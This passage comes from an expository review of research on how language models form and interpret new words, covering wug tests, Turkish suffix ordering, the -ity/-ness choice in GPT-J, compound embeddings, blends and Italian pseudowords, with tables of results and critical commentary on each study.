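| Random order | 25.0 | 24.2 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.7 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 34.4 |
| Native speakers | 97.1 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 83.3 |

The human figures come from two speakers of each language, who answered a sample of 60 or 70 words per version. The gap is still too wide to be an accident of sampling, but most of it has little to do with new words. In Turkish, GPT-4 was 43 points behind the speakers on real roots and 51 points behind on invented ones.

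The number of endings mattered more. With invented Turkish roots, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when there was one ending, 56% with three, 24% with five and 10% with seven. The speakers scored between 80% and 100% however many endings there were. A word with one ending has only one possible order, so the 97% shows little beyond GPT-4's ability to join two strings. When the researchers listed the endings in the correct order, accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in ordering them.

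GPT-4 made different kinds of errors on real and invented roots. In a sample of its wrong answers on real roots, 31% were ungrammatical, but 67% contained endings that were not on the list, because GPT-4 had written a familiar word with that root. This resembles ChatGPT's real-word bias. With an invented root, GPT-4 had no familiar word to use, and 79% of the wrong answers were ungrammatical.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help. The model tended to add the endings in the order they were listed, reach an impossible word early on, assign it a meaning and continue. On real words, GPT-4 did about equally well when the researchers gave it its own tokenizer's pieces instead of morphemes.

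A model might recognise a correct word without being able to build it, so the researchers also asked for yes-or-no judgments. For each word they showed the correct form and up to four wrong orders, and counted the item as solved only if the model judged every version correctly. GPT-4 did much worse on this task when the root was invented. It solved 77% of the Turkish items with real roots and 51% of those with invented ones, while the speakers solved 96% and 98%.

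### More text or simpler grammar

ChatGPT did better in German than in English, although English has simpler plurals and far more text online. Anh Dang, Limor Raviv and Lukas Galke (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated wug tests in six languages and concluded that models do better in languages with more predictable forms. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) compared these two explanations directly.

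The study used 30 invented nouns in each of four languages, made by changing the first consonant of real nouns, as in "bocket" and "rospital". Forty native speakers of each language and six models gave their plurals. The complexity score in the table comes from a database of grammatical features, and a higher score means more complex grammar.

| Language | Speakers in the world | Complexity score | Human accuracy |
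|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% |
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% |

Overall, five of the six models did about as well as people, and in English they did significantly better. GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral got every Spanish plural right. The sixth model, BERT, failed almost completely, probably because it fills a blank with a single token and so cannot produce "watellites".

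The five successful models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. Community size predicted their accuracy better than complexity did. The strongest evidence is that Spanish and Catalan are almost equally complex, yet the models were much more accurate in Spanish. But four languages are very few for separating two explanations, especially when other differences between the languages could matter. For example, Spanish plurals are very regular, which the complexity scores may not reflect because they cover the whole grammar. Community size is also only a rough guide to the amount of training text. Pantelidou and colleagues point out that Basque, with about 800,000 speakers, has six times as many Wikipedia articles as Swahili, with 150 million.

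People scored low in English partly because of how the test was marked. Only "sunguses" counted as the plural of "sungus", so anyone who wrote "sungi", by analogy with "fungi", lost the point. Berko accepted "glang", which adults in her study formed by the same kind of analogy. Other human errors were typos or misunderstandings, such as answering "yes" to "Now there are two?". A model may therefore outscore people on this test just by making fewer careless mistakes.

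### Test words that models may have read

Once researchers publish an invented word such as "wug", later models may train on it. Weissweiler and colleagues therefore made new words, but then released them online for other researchers, following published guidelines for sharing test data.

If test words leak into a model's training data along with the answers, the model can repeat those answers. When only the words leak, it still has to work out the form, but the strings are no longer entirely new to it. The preprint of Hofmann and colleagues' study of GPT-J lists all 200 of its invented adjectives without the nouns that people preferred, but the researchers later put people's answers online too. Neither could have been in GPT-J's training data, but both might be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

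None of these studies measures how much leakage raises scores, so comparing an old model with a new one on the same published words could overstate progress. Researchers can easily generate a new list for every test with UniPseudo, the program behind the 200 adjectives, which strings together letter pairs from a list of real words. Hand-made words also need checking, since "danta", one of the invented Spanish nouns in Pantelidou and colleagues' test, is a real word for the tapir.

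### New words in GPT-2's own writing

Researchers can look for new words in text that a model writes freely instead of giving it test words. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues did this with the largest version of GPT-2 in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023). They gave it 1,000 passages to continue and picked out every word that appeared neither in its 7.7 billion words of training text nor earlier in the passage. About two words in every thousand were new, the same rate as in the human originals. The researchers then judged these words by hand.

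| Judgment of the new words | Human text | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | 99% | 96% |
| Grammatical in its sentence | 97% | 94% |
| Meaning clearly or probably unsuitable | 0.3% | 11.6% |

GPT-2 coined "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness", and chose correctly between "-s" and "-es" in 72 of 74 new plurals. Its mistakes included "SQLes" and "752th". Like people, it was far more likely to put quotation marks around new words than around other words, so some information about a word's newness seems to affect what it writes. It was weakest on meaning, and in one passage described a "no-knockout" version of a game as one in which the player can be knocked out.

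These scores are not comparable with wug test scores, because a model that writes freely can avoid difficult words. In a wug test, ChatGPT had to produce a past tense for "dedo" even if it had no good candidate.

McCoy and colleagues also looked for evidence of how GPT-2 forms new words. Most new plurals, like a child's "wugs", could come from either a rule or analogy, but in a few cases one explanation seemed more likely. GPT-2 wrote "LHAWs" as the plural of "LHAW", an abbreviation that first appeared in its prompt. Analogy requires information about which words are similar, which GPT-2 was very unlikely to have for a new string, so the researchers attributed the plural to a rule-like process. Elsewhere, GPT-2 turned the Spanish loanword "torero" ("bullfighter") into "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros", apparently by replacing "tore" with other forms of the verb "tear". No English rule adds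 "-ro" to a verb, so analogy is the better explanation. These are isolated examples, and a systematic comparison needs a pattern for which rules and analogy predict different words.

### A choice between "-ity" and "-ness"

Hofmann and colleagues found such a pattern in how English makes nouns from adjectives, in a study of GPT-J published in *PNAS* in May 2025. English has two common endings for these nouns, "-ity" and "-ness", as in "availability" and "selfishness". The choice between them is nearly fixed after some adjective endings and varies after others. The table gives the number of different nouns of each kind in the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus.

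| Adjective ends in | Invented example | Nouns in "-ity" | Nouns in "-ness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 11,081 | 1,034 |
| -ish | friquish | 0 | 1,502 |
| -ive | cormasive | 4,508 | 2,438 |
| -ous | momogorous | 1,372 | 2,450 |

A rule and an analogy both predict "friquishness", because every noun in the table formed from a known "-ish" adjective ends in "-ness". This is a problem for much earlier work, which took correct behaviour on regular patterns as a sign that models had learned rules. Only the variable endings, "-ive" and "-ous", can distinguish between the two explanations.

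The researchers trained a rule learner and an analogy model on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile, so both learned from the same vocabulary as GPT-J. They then compared both models' choices with the nouns to which GPT-J assigned higher probability for the 50 invented adjectives with each ending.

### How the two models work

The rule learner is the Minimal Generalization Learner, which Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes designed for English past tenses. It works on the sounds of words:

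1. It starts with pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity".
2. It compares pairs that change in the same way and keeps what they have in common. "Sensitive" and "creative" both end in "-tive", which gives the rule "use '-ity' after '-tive'".
3. It compares the resulting rules in the same way to get more general ones.
4. It scores each rule by how often it gives the right noun among the words it applies to, and lowers the score if there are few such words. A rule that is right 5 times out of 5 therefore scores lower than one that is right 1,000 times out of 1,000.
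5. For a new adjective, it uses the highest-scoring rule that applies.

The analogy model, the Generalized Context Model, comes from Robert Nosofsky's work in the 1980s on how people sort things into categories. It forms no rules. It stores every known pair and compares a new adjective with all of them. In its usual form, the support for an ending is

support = Σ_j n_j × e^(−d_ij / s)

The sum runs over all stored adjectives j that take the ending. d_ij is the distance in sound between the new adjective i and the stored adjective j, s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and n_j is the weight of the stored pair. The model chooses the ending with more support. If s is 1, an adjective at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 4 contributes 0.018, so one close neighbour counts as much as 20 distant ones.

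Both models can learn from type frequency, which counts each noun once (n_j = 1), or from occurrence frequency, which sets n_j to the noun's count in the corpus. The choice can reverse a prediction. If ten of eleven equally similar adjectives have nouns in "-ity" that each occur once, and the eleventh has a noun in "-ness" that occurs a thousand times, type frequency favours "-ity" by ten to one, while occurrence frequency favours "-ness" by a hundred to one.

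The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the versions can disagree:

- The rule learner applies its rule for "-tive" and chooses "pepulativity", whichever way it counts.
- The analogy model gives the same answer when it counts each noun once. Among adjectives in "-lative", 88 nouns end in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness".
- The analogy model chooses "pepulativeness" when it counts occurrences. Several of the closest adjectives have common nouns in "-ness". One of them, "manipulative", has both nouns in the Pile, so it supports the two endings equally when each noun counts once. But "manipulativeness" is 59 times as common as "manipulativity", so counting occurrences makes its support for "-ness" 59 times as strong.

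GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness".

### Which model matches GPT-J

A single word is weak evidence, so the comparison uses all 200. The table shows the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each version matched, compared with about half for guessing.

| Adjective ends in | Rules, each noun once | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, each noun once | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
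| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

As expected, all four versions made identical choices on the regular endings. On the variable ones, the analogy model that counts occurrences came closest to GPT-J. Hofmann and colleagues conclude from this result and the frequency effects described below that GPT-J does not form these nouns by rule.

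The fit is too loose to support so strong a conclusion. Even the best version missed about 30% of GPT-J's choices on the variable endings. For "-ive", its lead over the rule learner that counts occurrences was only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. When both models counted each noun once, the rule learner did better than the analogy model on both endings. Analogy combined with occurrence counts therefore had a clear advantage only for "-ous", and only over one particular rule learner. A different set of rules might fit better.

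The best version also uses only the sounds of words, so it lacks GPT-J's information about what the parts of real words mean. The prompts add some noise, since results varied with their wording, and four of the 12, such as "Noun:", did not include the adjective.

The results from GPT-4 give mixed support. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities, so the researchers prompted the model to choose a noun instead. Hofmann and colleagues report in their preprint that the analogy model that counts occurrences was again the closest match. It matched 80% of GPT-4's choices for "-ous" but only 50% for "-ive", which is no better than guessing.

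### Frequency effects on familiar nouns

GPT-J might still use a rule for the regular endings and analogy for the rest, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for people. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues examined nouns from GPT-J's training data.

The first test measured how closely GPT-J's preferences followed its training corpus, the Pile. For 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings, GPT-J preferred the more common noun 89.5% of the time. Agreement ranged from 79% for "-ous" to 99.9% for "-less". Even for "-ive", where the ending is a poor guide, agreement was 84%, so GPT-J must have stored something about many individual nouns.

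They then selected adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference between the two nouns' log-probabilities, and compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. If, as one theory holds, speakers build regular words by rule and do not store them, a regular noun's frequency should make no difference. But GPT-J's confidence was higher for the frequent nouns with every adjective ending and every prompt, including endings that almost always take "-ness".

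Frequency had the smallest effect where one ending dominates and the largest where the two compete, and the amount of competition accounted for about 75% of the variation in the size of the effect. An analogy model predicts this pattern. A rare noun from an "-ish" adjective has neighbours that all take "-ness", so GPT-J can be confident without much memory of the noun itself. The neighbours of an "-ive" adjective take different endings, so GPT-J's memory of the particular noun matters more.

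This is good evidence against the theory that regular forms leave no trace in memory, but weaker evidence about how GPT-J handles new words. Hofmann and colleagues mention at the outset that a model might memorise examples and still generalise only by rule. Such a model would also be more confident about nouns it had seen often, because training on text raises the probability of frequent strings. For invented adjectives with regular endings, the rule learner and the analogy model fit GPT-J equally well, so GPT-J could still be using a rule for them.

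### Do people choose the same nouns?

Earlier research had suggested that people extend a pattern according to its type frequency, the number of different words that follow it. Hearing "manipulativeness" many times would therefore not make "-ness" more attractive for a new word. To compare people with the models, Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for the same invented adjectives. Each adjective received 11 answers, and the more popular noun counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of adjectives on which each model matched the majority choice.

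| Adjective ends in | Rules, each noun once | Analogy, each noun once | Analogy, occurrences | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| -ish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| -ive | 72.0 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 44.0 |
| -ous | 56.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 40.0 |

The analogy model that counts each noun once matched people most closely, and both types of model did worse when they counted every occurrence. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-J did on the regular endings but less well on the variable ones. The researchers conclude that both language models rely too heavily on how often individual words occur, and that GPT-4 may do so more than GPT-J.

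The human answers are an unreliable standard for the variable endings, because the speakers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the preprint by Hofmann and colleagues reports 0.90 for "-ish" and 0.59 for "-able", but only 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous". For many adjectives, the "correct" noun may have won by six votes to five. Random guessing on 50 such choices would usually score between 36% and 64%, so none of the language models' results for "-ive" and "-ous" is clearly different from guessing. The results show that GPT-4 failed to reproduce the majority's choices, but not that it follows some other, less human principle.

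The speakers' answers for "-ous" don't fit type frequency well either. The Pile has more distinct nouns in "-ousness" than in "-osity" and its variants, yet the speakers chose "-ity" slightly more often, 52.5% of the time. Total occurrences are consistent with that preference, at about 7.5 million for "-ity" and 5.9 million for "-ness". The researchers suggest that the mismatch with type frequency may also arise because some speakers treat "-osity" as a single ending, and because most participants were university-educated, while much of the Pile is informal web text.

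In a last test, Hofmann and colleagues used 2,835 real but rare words for which an older study had collected familiarity ratings. People find a word like "precancellation" familiar even if they have seldom met it, because they know its parts. They rated the 1,005 words with recognisable parts as significantly more familiar than the other 1,830, whereas GPT-J gave the words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities. The researchers see this as further evidence that GPT-J tracks occurrences and lacks a human-like mental dictionary of words and their parts. But familiarity and probability are not equivalent, because a rare word should get a low probability even if the model recognises every part of it.

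## Guessing the meaning of a new word from its parts

A model can choose between "pepulativity" and "pepulativeness" without any information about what "pepulative" means, but understanding a new word takes more than that. Someone who meets "bookstore" for the first time has to find the parts "book" and "store", recognise that the second part gives the kind of thing (a bookstore is a store), and guess how the two are related. The word doesn't specify that relation, which varies between compounds. For example, a toy store sells toys, but a corner store is on a corner. Linguists call this process composition, building the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine.

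Nobody could work out from "dumb" and "bell" that a dumbbell is a weight for exercise, so a model has to learn that meaning separately. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) explains that the object got its name because it looked like a church bell but was dumb, or silent.

### Adding the vectors of the parts

Nagar and colleagues tested whether the vector of a compound can be calculated from the vectors of its two parts. They used embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn any piece of text into a single vector, and compared them with BERT. Their main test set had 8,956 English compounds. In the formulas below, u is the first part's vector and v is the second's, and each function predicts a vector for the whole word. The scores are average cosine similarities between the predicted vector and the one Mistral's model produced.

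| Function | Predicted vector | Real compounds | Invented compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | u + v | 0.854 | 0.862 |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| Multiplication | u_i × v_i, for each position i | −0.042 | −0.037 |
| Dilation | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| Ridge regression | Au + Bv | 0.914 | 0.925 |
| Small neural network | learned from u and v | 0.854 | 0.827 |

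Dilation stretches the part of v that points along u by a factor of λ. The result is still a weighted sum of u and v, so it predictably scores like addition. Ridge regression learns two matrices, A and B, with a penalty that keeps their entries small. It did best with all three newer models, but plain addition, which has no learned parameters, came close with two of them. Multiplication failed everywhere, probably because these vectors contain negative numbers, and multiplying two negatives in the same position gives a positive.

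A high cosine means little if all the vectors in a model are alike. Addition scored 0.891 with BERT, higher than with Mistral, but random pairs of unrelated compounds were often about as similar. Nagar and colleagues therefore compared the scores with those of 1,000 random pairs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The divergence for addition was 0.29 with BERT and about 0.82 with each of the newer models.

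To make the invented compounds, they recombined the first and second parts of the real ones, removed any existing words and drew 10,000 at random, including "zoodough", "widowrise" and "hemnut". As the table shows, most of the functions predicted the vectors of these words slightly better than those of real compounds. This is expected, because "zoodough" has no established meaning that could move its vector away from those of its parts.

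Nagar and colleagues concluded that the ability to guess a new word's meaning from its parts comes from the models' design and not from their training data. The comparison cannot show this, because the models had learned "zoo" and "dough" from text, along with many real compounds. Separating the two explanations would require testing an untrained model of the same design.

It is also unclear how much of the meaning the sum captures. Addition gives "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same vector, although one is a boat and the other a building. For real compounds, people's ratings of how well the parts predict the meaning correlated only weakly with the sum's accuracy (0.22 to 0.28 in the newer models). Nobody rated the invented compounds. Nagar and colleagues assumed that people would take "zoodough" to mean something like dough used in a zoo, but a vector close to both "zoo" and "dough" would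 fit animal-shaped dough equally well.

### Explaining how the parts are related

Asking a model to explain a compound tests whether it can supply the unstated relation between the nouns. *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (Li, Carlson and Potts, 2022) builds on an earlier experiment in which people explained 38 new compounds. People tended to mention how someone makes or uses the thing if it was a man-made object, such as a "stew skillet", and an essential property, such as where it lives, if it was a plant or animal, such as a "swamp squash".

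GPT-3 followed the same tendencies, and its mix of relations correlated with people's at 0.93 in the best of 12 settings. The researchers then replaced the familiar words with the strings "gmtomflxri" and "putrlv" and defined them in the prompt as, for example, a tropical yellow fruit and a piece of furniture. The correlation fell to 0.105. Many answers were unusable, and about 30% of those reversed the two parts, as if a banana table were a kind of banana.

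Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 relied on what it knew about particular words rather than on a general distinction between objects and natural things. The second test was also harder because GPT-3 had to keep track of two definitions, and some combinations, such as "cider nut", made little sense even in ordinary words.

Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, asked GPT-3 to paraphrase 110 established compounds and 105 rare or new ones, such as "chocolate crocodile" (chocolate in the shape of a crocodile). Three people judged each paraphrase, which passed if most of them accepted it. GPT-3's paraphrases passed 95.6% of the time for the established compounds and 83.8% for the rare or new ones. Paraphrases written by people for the rare or new compounds passed 73.3% of the time.

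The human figure is probably too low. The human answers came from online workers who earned 12 cents per compound, which gave them an incentive to hurry, and Coil and Shwartz found that some of the human answers the judges rejected were reasonable. They had also kept only compounds they could interpret themselves, so a careful person should have done well.

GPT-3 wrongly described a chocolate crocodile as "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", apparently repeating a description of crocodiles and ignoring the chocolate. To see how often GPT-3 copied, Coil and Shwartz searched a large web corpus for every string of three to five words in its paraphrases. For established compounds, strings from correct paraphrases were more likely to be in the corpus than strings from incorrect ones. For rare compounds, they were less likely to be there. Short strings such as "made out of"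 are common, so a match does not prove copying, but the reversal suggests that GPT-3's good explanations of new compounds were mostly not copies. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so both studies are better evidence of what such tests can distinguish than of what current models can do.

### Is analogy enough?

A model might also interpret a new combination by analogy with one it knows. If a chocolate bunny is chocolate in the shape of a bunny, a chocolate crocodile is probably chocolate in the shape of a crocodile. The model would not need to compose the meanings of the two words, because the answer comes from another phrase.

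Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) studied this in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* with questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" The answer depends on both the adjective and the noun. A counterfeit watch is a watch, and homemade cookies are cookies, but homemade money is not really money. They used people's answers, given on a five-point scale, for 798 phrases, 180 of which never occur in a large web corpus.

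*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), an earlier paper that used the same questions, found that recent models could match the spread of people's answers for up to 75% of phrases. The models did equally well on phrases absent from the corpus, but they had trouble with odd cases such as "homemade cat".

The analogy model works as follows:

1. It stores people's answers for the 279 most common phrases.
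2. For a new phrase, such as "counterfeit scarf", it looks for similar nouns, and in one version also a similar adjective.
3. It keeps up to five of the closest stored phrases, such as "counterfeit watch" or "fake watch".
4. It predicts the spread of answers for the new phrase from theirs.

Ross and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so lower scores are better. On phrases absent from the corpus, the analogy model scored 0.25 at best and Llama 3 70B scored 0.17. Resampling people's own answers gave 0.05, roughly the gap that chance would produce. The analogy model scored 0.81 for "homemade money", because almost everything else people call homemade is the real thing. Its errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's, so the two systems also failed on different phrases.

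People had similar trouble when Ross and colleagues told them to use analogy. The 143 participants found an analogy for 56% of the questions. Nobody found one for "fake impression", and those who found one for "homemade money" gave very different answers from people who had reasoned freely. With at most 12 answers per phrase, no single phrase showed a statistically significant difference. Some of the analogies may have depended on composition, since a person who likens a false impression to a wrong interpretation has probably understood the phrase first.

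Analogy therefore accounts for many of these inferences, but not all. The evidence that something else is involved is fairly good for people but weaker for language models. The analogy model had only 279 phrases to draw on, whereas Llama was trained on a vast number, so Llama could be using analogies that were unavailable to the smaller model. Ross and colleagues do not claim to have proved that Llama composes meanings.

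This result also differs from the one for "-ity" and "-ness", where an analogy model matched GPT-J most closely. The two results are compatible, because choosing an ending depends largely on the spelling and sound of similar words, while deciding whether homemade money is money requires knowing what makes something money.

### From phrases to single words

In a phrase such as "counterfeit scarf", a space separates the parts, and both words appear in the model's training data. When the new term is a single word, the model has to find the parts itself, and if the word is a blend, some of their letters may be missing.

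Pinter, Jacobs and Eisenstein (2020), in *Will it Unblend?*, tested whether BERT composes new words from their parts. They collected 142 blends and 170 compounds that first appeared in the *New York Times* between 2017 and 2019. They gave BERT each word in its original sentence, then the same sentence with the word's sources written out, so that "shoptics" became "shop optics". If BERT had composed the word from its parts, the word and its written-out sources should have had similar vectors.

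In every layer of the network, BERT's vectors for compounds were similar to those for their parts, even for compounds such as "deathbox", a dangerous car, whose meaning the parts only hint at. Similar vectors are therefore evidence that BERT detected the parts, but not that it understood the word. The vectors for blends differed much more from those for their parts, especially in the early layers.

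To find the cause, Pinter and colleagues made artificial blends by removing letters from the compounds, which turned "junk" and "time" into "junime". BERT handled these about as badly as real blends, so the missing letters were the main problem. Telling BERT where to split the blends hardly helped. A correct split of "shoptics" still leaves "tics" instead of "optics".

Recovering the source words was harder still. The best method ranked the right pair first for 26% of blends when given the correct split, a list of possible sources and the surrounding sentence. Without the sentence, the figure was 13%. The sentence often revealed the source words, as when an article about "eggcessories" repeatedly mentioned eggs.

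Results on phrases thus apply fairly well to compounds written as one word, at least where the model can recognise both parts. BERT did this even though its tokenizer split only about a third of the compounds in the right place. The results apply poorly to blends and not at all to a word like "wug".

Blends and abbreviations remain difficult for newer models, although the best have improved. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for the source words of 396 Korean blends and abbreviations, such as "danmato", from "dalda" ("sweet") and "tomato". They list this among the tasks on which current models have clear limitations. Average scores were around 30 to 50 out of 100 on most of the benchmark's tasks, which also include writing definitions and sorting words into categories.

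*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested an easier task, choosing from six options how a Korean word had been formed. Without definitions, GPT-5.6 was right for 80% of words that appeared before its training data ended and 67% of later ones, while the average for 13 commercial models was 54% and 49%. With definitions, GPT-5.6 was right for 82% and 83%. Guessing would give about 17%. These scores are not comparable with those for English blends, because choosing a label such as "abbreviation" does not require the model to name the missing words.

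### Compounds and blends that models coin

Models also combine parts into new words when they write. The new words that McCoy and colleagues collected from GPT-2 include the compounds "life-months", "hill-elves" and "sputterball". The first two are easy to interpret, but the meaning of "sputterball" is unclear.

*Dark & Stormy* (2025) compares entries to a contest for deliberately terrible opening sentences with sentences that models wrote in the same style. In the human entries, 10% of adjective-noun pairs occurred fewer than 100 times in a large corpus, compared with 4% in the openings of published novels. The models used even more rare pairs than the human contestants. Rare phrasing was part of the humor, so the result shows that models readily produce unusual combinations when the style calls for them, but it doesn't show that the combinations make sense.

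Kim and colleagues compared words coined by models with words coined by people. In their first test, they gave a model the parts of a real Korean word that it had been unable to define and asked it to build the word. GPT-5.6 produced the exact human word 63% of the time, and the commercial models averaged 37%. Adding a description of the concept raised that average by only half a percentage point. The models seem to have relied mainly on the usual ways of shortening and joining Korean words.

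In the second test, four copies of a model spent twelve rounds discussing a situation for which Korean speakers had coined a word, without being told to invent a name. The researchers then asked each copy whether a name had emerged, and counted a name only if at least two copies gave it. GPT-5.6 produced such a name every time, and 47% of these names matched the human coinage, while GPT-3.5 never produced one. The models favoured abbreviations, and the results depended on how the researchers framed the conversation.

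These percentages come from few scenarios, apparently 19 for GPT-5.6. A word that a model cannot define may still have appeared in its training data, so some matches could reflect faint memory. The four participants were copies of one model, which makes it easier for them to agree on a name than it would be for unrelated participants.

### Words with no meaningful parts

A word such as "wug" has no meaningful parts to combine, but its sound and spelling may still hint at a meaning. Several English words that begin with "gl-", such as "glitter" and "glow", have to do with shining, so a reader might guess that an invented word with the same beginning does too. Linguists call such statistical links between form and meaning systematicity.

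Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested whether language models pick up these links in Italian. They reused two experiments that Daniele Gatti and colleagues had published in 2024, each with 50 questions and 60 native speakers:

- In the first, people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" ("alcoholism"), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning.
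- In the second, they saw an invented word, such as "troganerio", and chose between two real ones, "plotone" ("platoon") and "assessore" (a local government official).

One option in each pair was closer to the target according to fastText, which builds a word's vector from all its short strings of letters. The researchers matched the options for length and for how many letters differed from the target, so that people could not just pick the one that looked most similar.

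Chen and colleagues asked five models the same questions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answer directly, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason first, and Minerva 7B is a small model trained from scratch with Italian as a primary language. Each model answered every question three times, and its most frequent answer counted. There were two prompts, a plain one and one that told the model to answer as a young native speaker of Italian. The table shows the percentage of individual human answers that each model matched, where guessing would score 50.

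| Model | Invented options, plain | Invented options, as a speaker | Real options, plain | Real options, as a speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 58.9 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| o4-mini | 56.1 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| Minerva 7B | 58.8 | 54.8 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| fastText | 66.3 | – | 58.1 | – |

When both options were invented, only Minerva with the plain prompt did significantly better than chance. But Minerva gave no valid answer to some questions, and on the 35 that every model answered, its lead over chance was no longer significant. All the models scored well below fastText, a far simpler program.

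With real words as options, the other four models beat chance with at least one prompt. GPT-4o's 59.7% is slightly above fastText's 58.1%, but it is the best of ten results, and GPT-4o scored 56.4% with the plain prompt. Across all the models, telling them to answer as a native speaker made no significant difference.

People often disagreed with one another, which limits how high any score could go. Chen and colleagues measured this disagreement by entropy, which for two options is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly. The average was 0.87 in both experiments, which corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29. A program that always gave the majority's answer could therefore have agreed with people on only about 71% of trials. fastText's 66.3% is close to that maximum, and the models' scores are less poor than they look. In the second experiment, neither fastText nor the models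 came near the maximum. People's preferences there were still stable, with two random halves of the group giving closely matching results (correlation 0.90), so people must have used cues that both fastText and the models miss.

The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer three times in a row on 16% to 60% of questions, depending on the model. Random guessing between two options would do so on 25%.

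Chen and colleagues then checked whether the models agreed with people more often when fastText measured a larger difference between the options. Only DeepSeek-R1 did, and only with real words as options. They also compared the length of the reasoning models' written reasoning with the time people took to answer, and found no consistent relation. With only 50 questions per experiment, both analyses could easily have missed a modest effect.

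The choice of questions favours fastText. Every pair contained one option that fastText rated as related and one that it did not, so the questions are rich in the cues fastText uses and may lack others that a language model could have learned. The high agreement between people and fastText still matters, because people could have ignored the cues fastText uses. But the experiment shows only that the models lack one kind of sensitivity to form, and they may have others.

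The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that fastText uses every short string of letters in a word, while a language model receives only one split of it. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into mes + etta, which isolates a real Italian diminutive ending, but it splits "silargloipe" into sil + arg + lo + ipe, which isolates nothing useful. The second explanation is that most of the models saw too little Italian. Minerva's result suggests this but is too fragile to confirm it. Testing a model that reads bytes would help check the first explanation, and repeating the experiment in English would help check the second. The models were far from the newest at the time, so the study doesn't show whether stronger ones would agree with people more often.

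## Learning a new word from its context or definition

When a word's form reveals little about its meaning, a reader needs a definition or sentences that use the word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether one definition was enough. The prompt began with a human-written example that defined an invented word and used it in a sentence. GPT-3 then received definitions of other invented words and had to write a sentence for each. One of the words was "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast. The researchers ran the test once, published every result, and judged all the sentences correct or at least plausible. GPT-3 also formed a past tense for the invented verb "screeg", in the slightly awkward phrase "screeghed at each other".

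A model can write a plausible sentence without using the definition, though. "The children farduddled in the garden" would make sense if "farduddle" meant almost any action. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) gave the same prompts to two smaller models, OPT and DeBERTa. OPT repeated the definition of "farduddle" instead of using the word, and for another word it repeated the worked example. DeBERTa mostly wrote fitting sentences, but those for "farduddle" and "screeg" gave little indication of what the words mean.

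"Learning a word" can refer to three abilities: using a word correctly when the prompt defines it, inferring its meaning from example sentences, and retaining it for later use. A model may have one without the others. The first two are forms of in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model does not retain the word for the next conversation. Retaining it requires changing the weights.

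### Reasoning with a defined word

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test that a model cannot pass by writing a vague sentence. It adapts puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The researchers replaced the word that decides the answer with an invented one and supplied its dictionary definition. For example, "feared" becomes "plested", and "to plest" is defined as to be scared of something or want to avoid it.

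The test has 496 items, 180 from the original Winograd Schema Challenge and 316 from WinoGrande, a larger collection that its makers filtered to remove puzzles solvable by word association. To get a model's answer, the researchers put each candidate in place of the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the text that followed:

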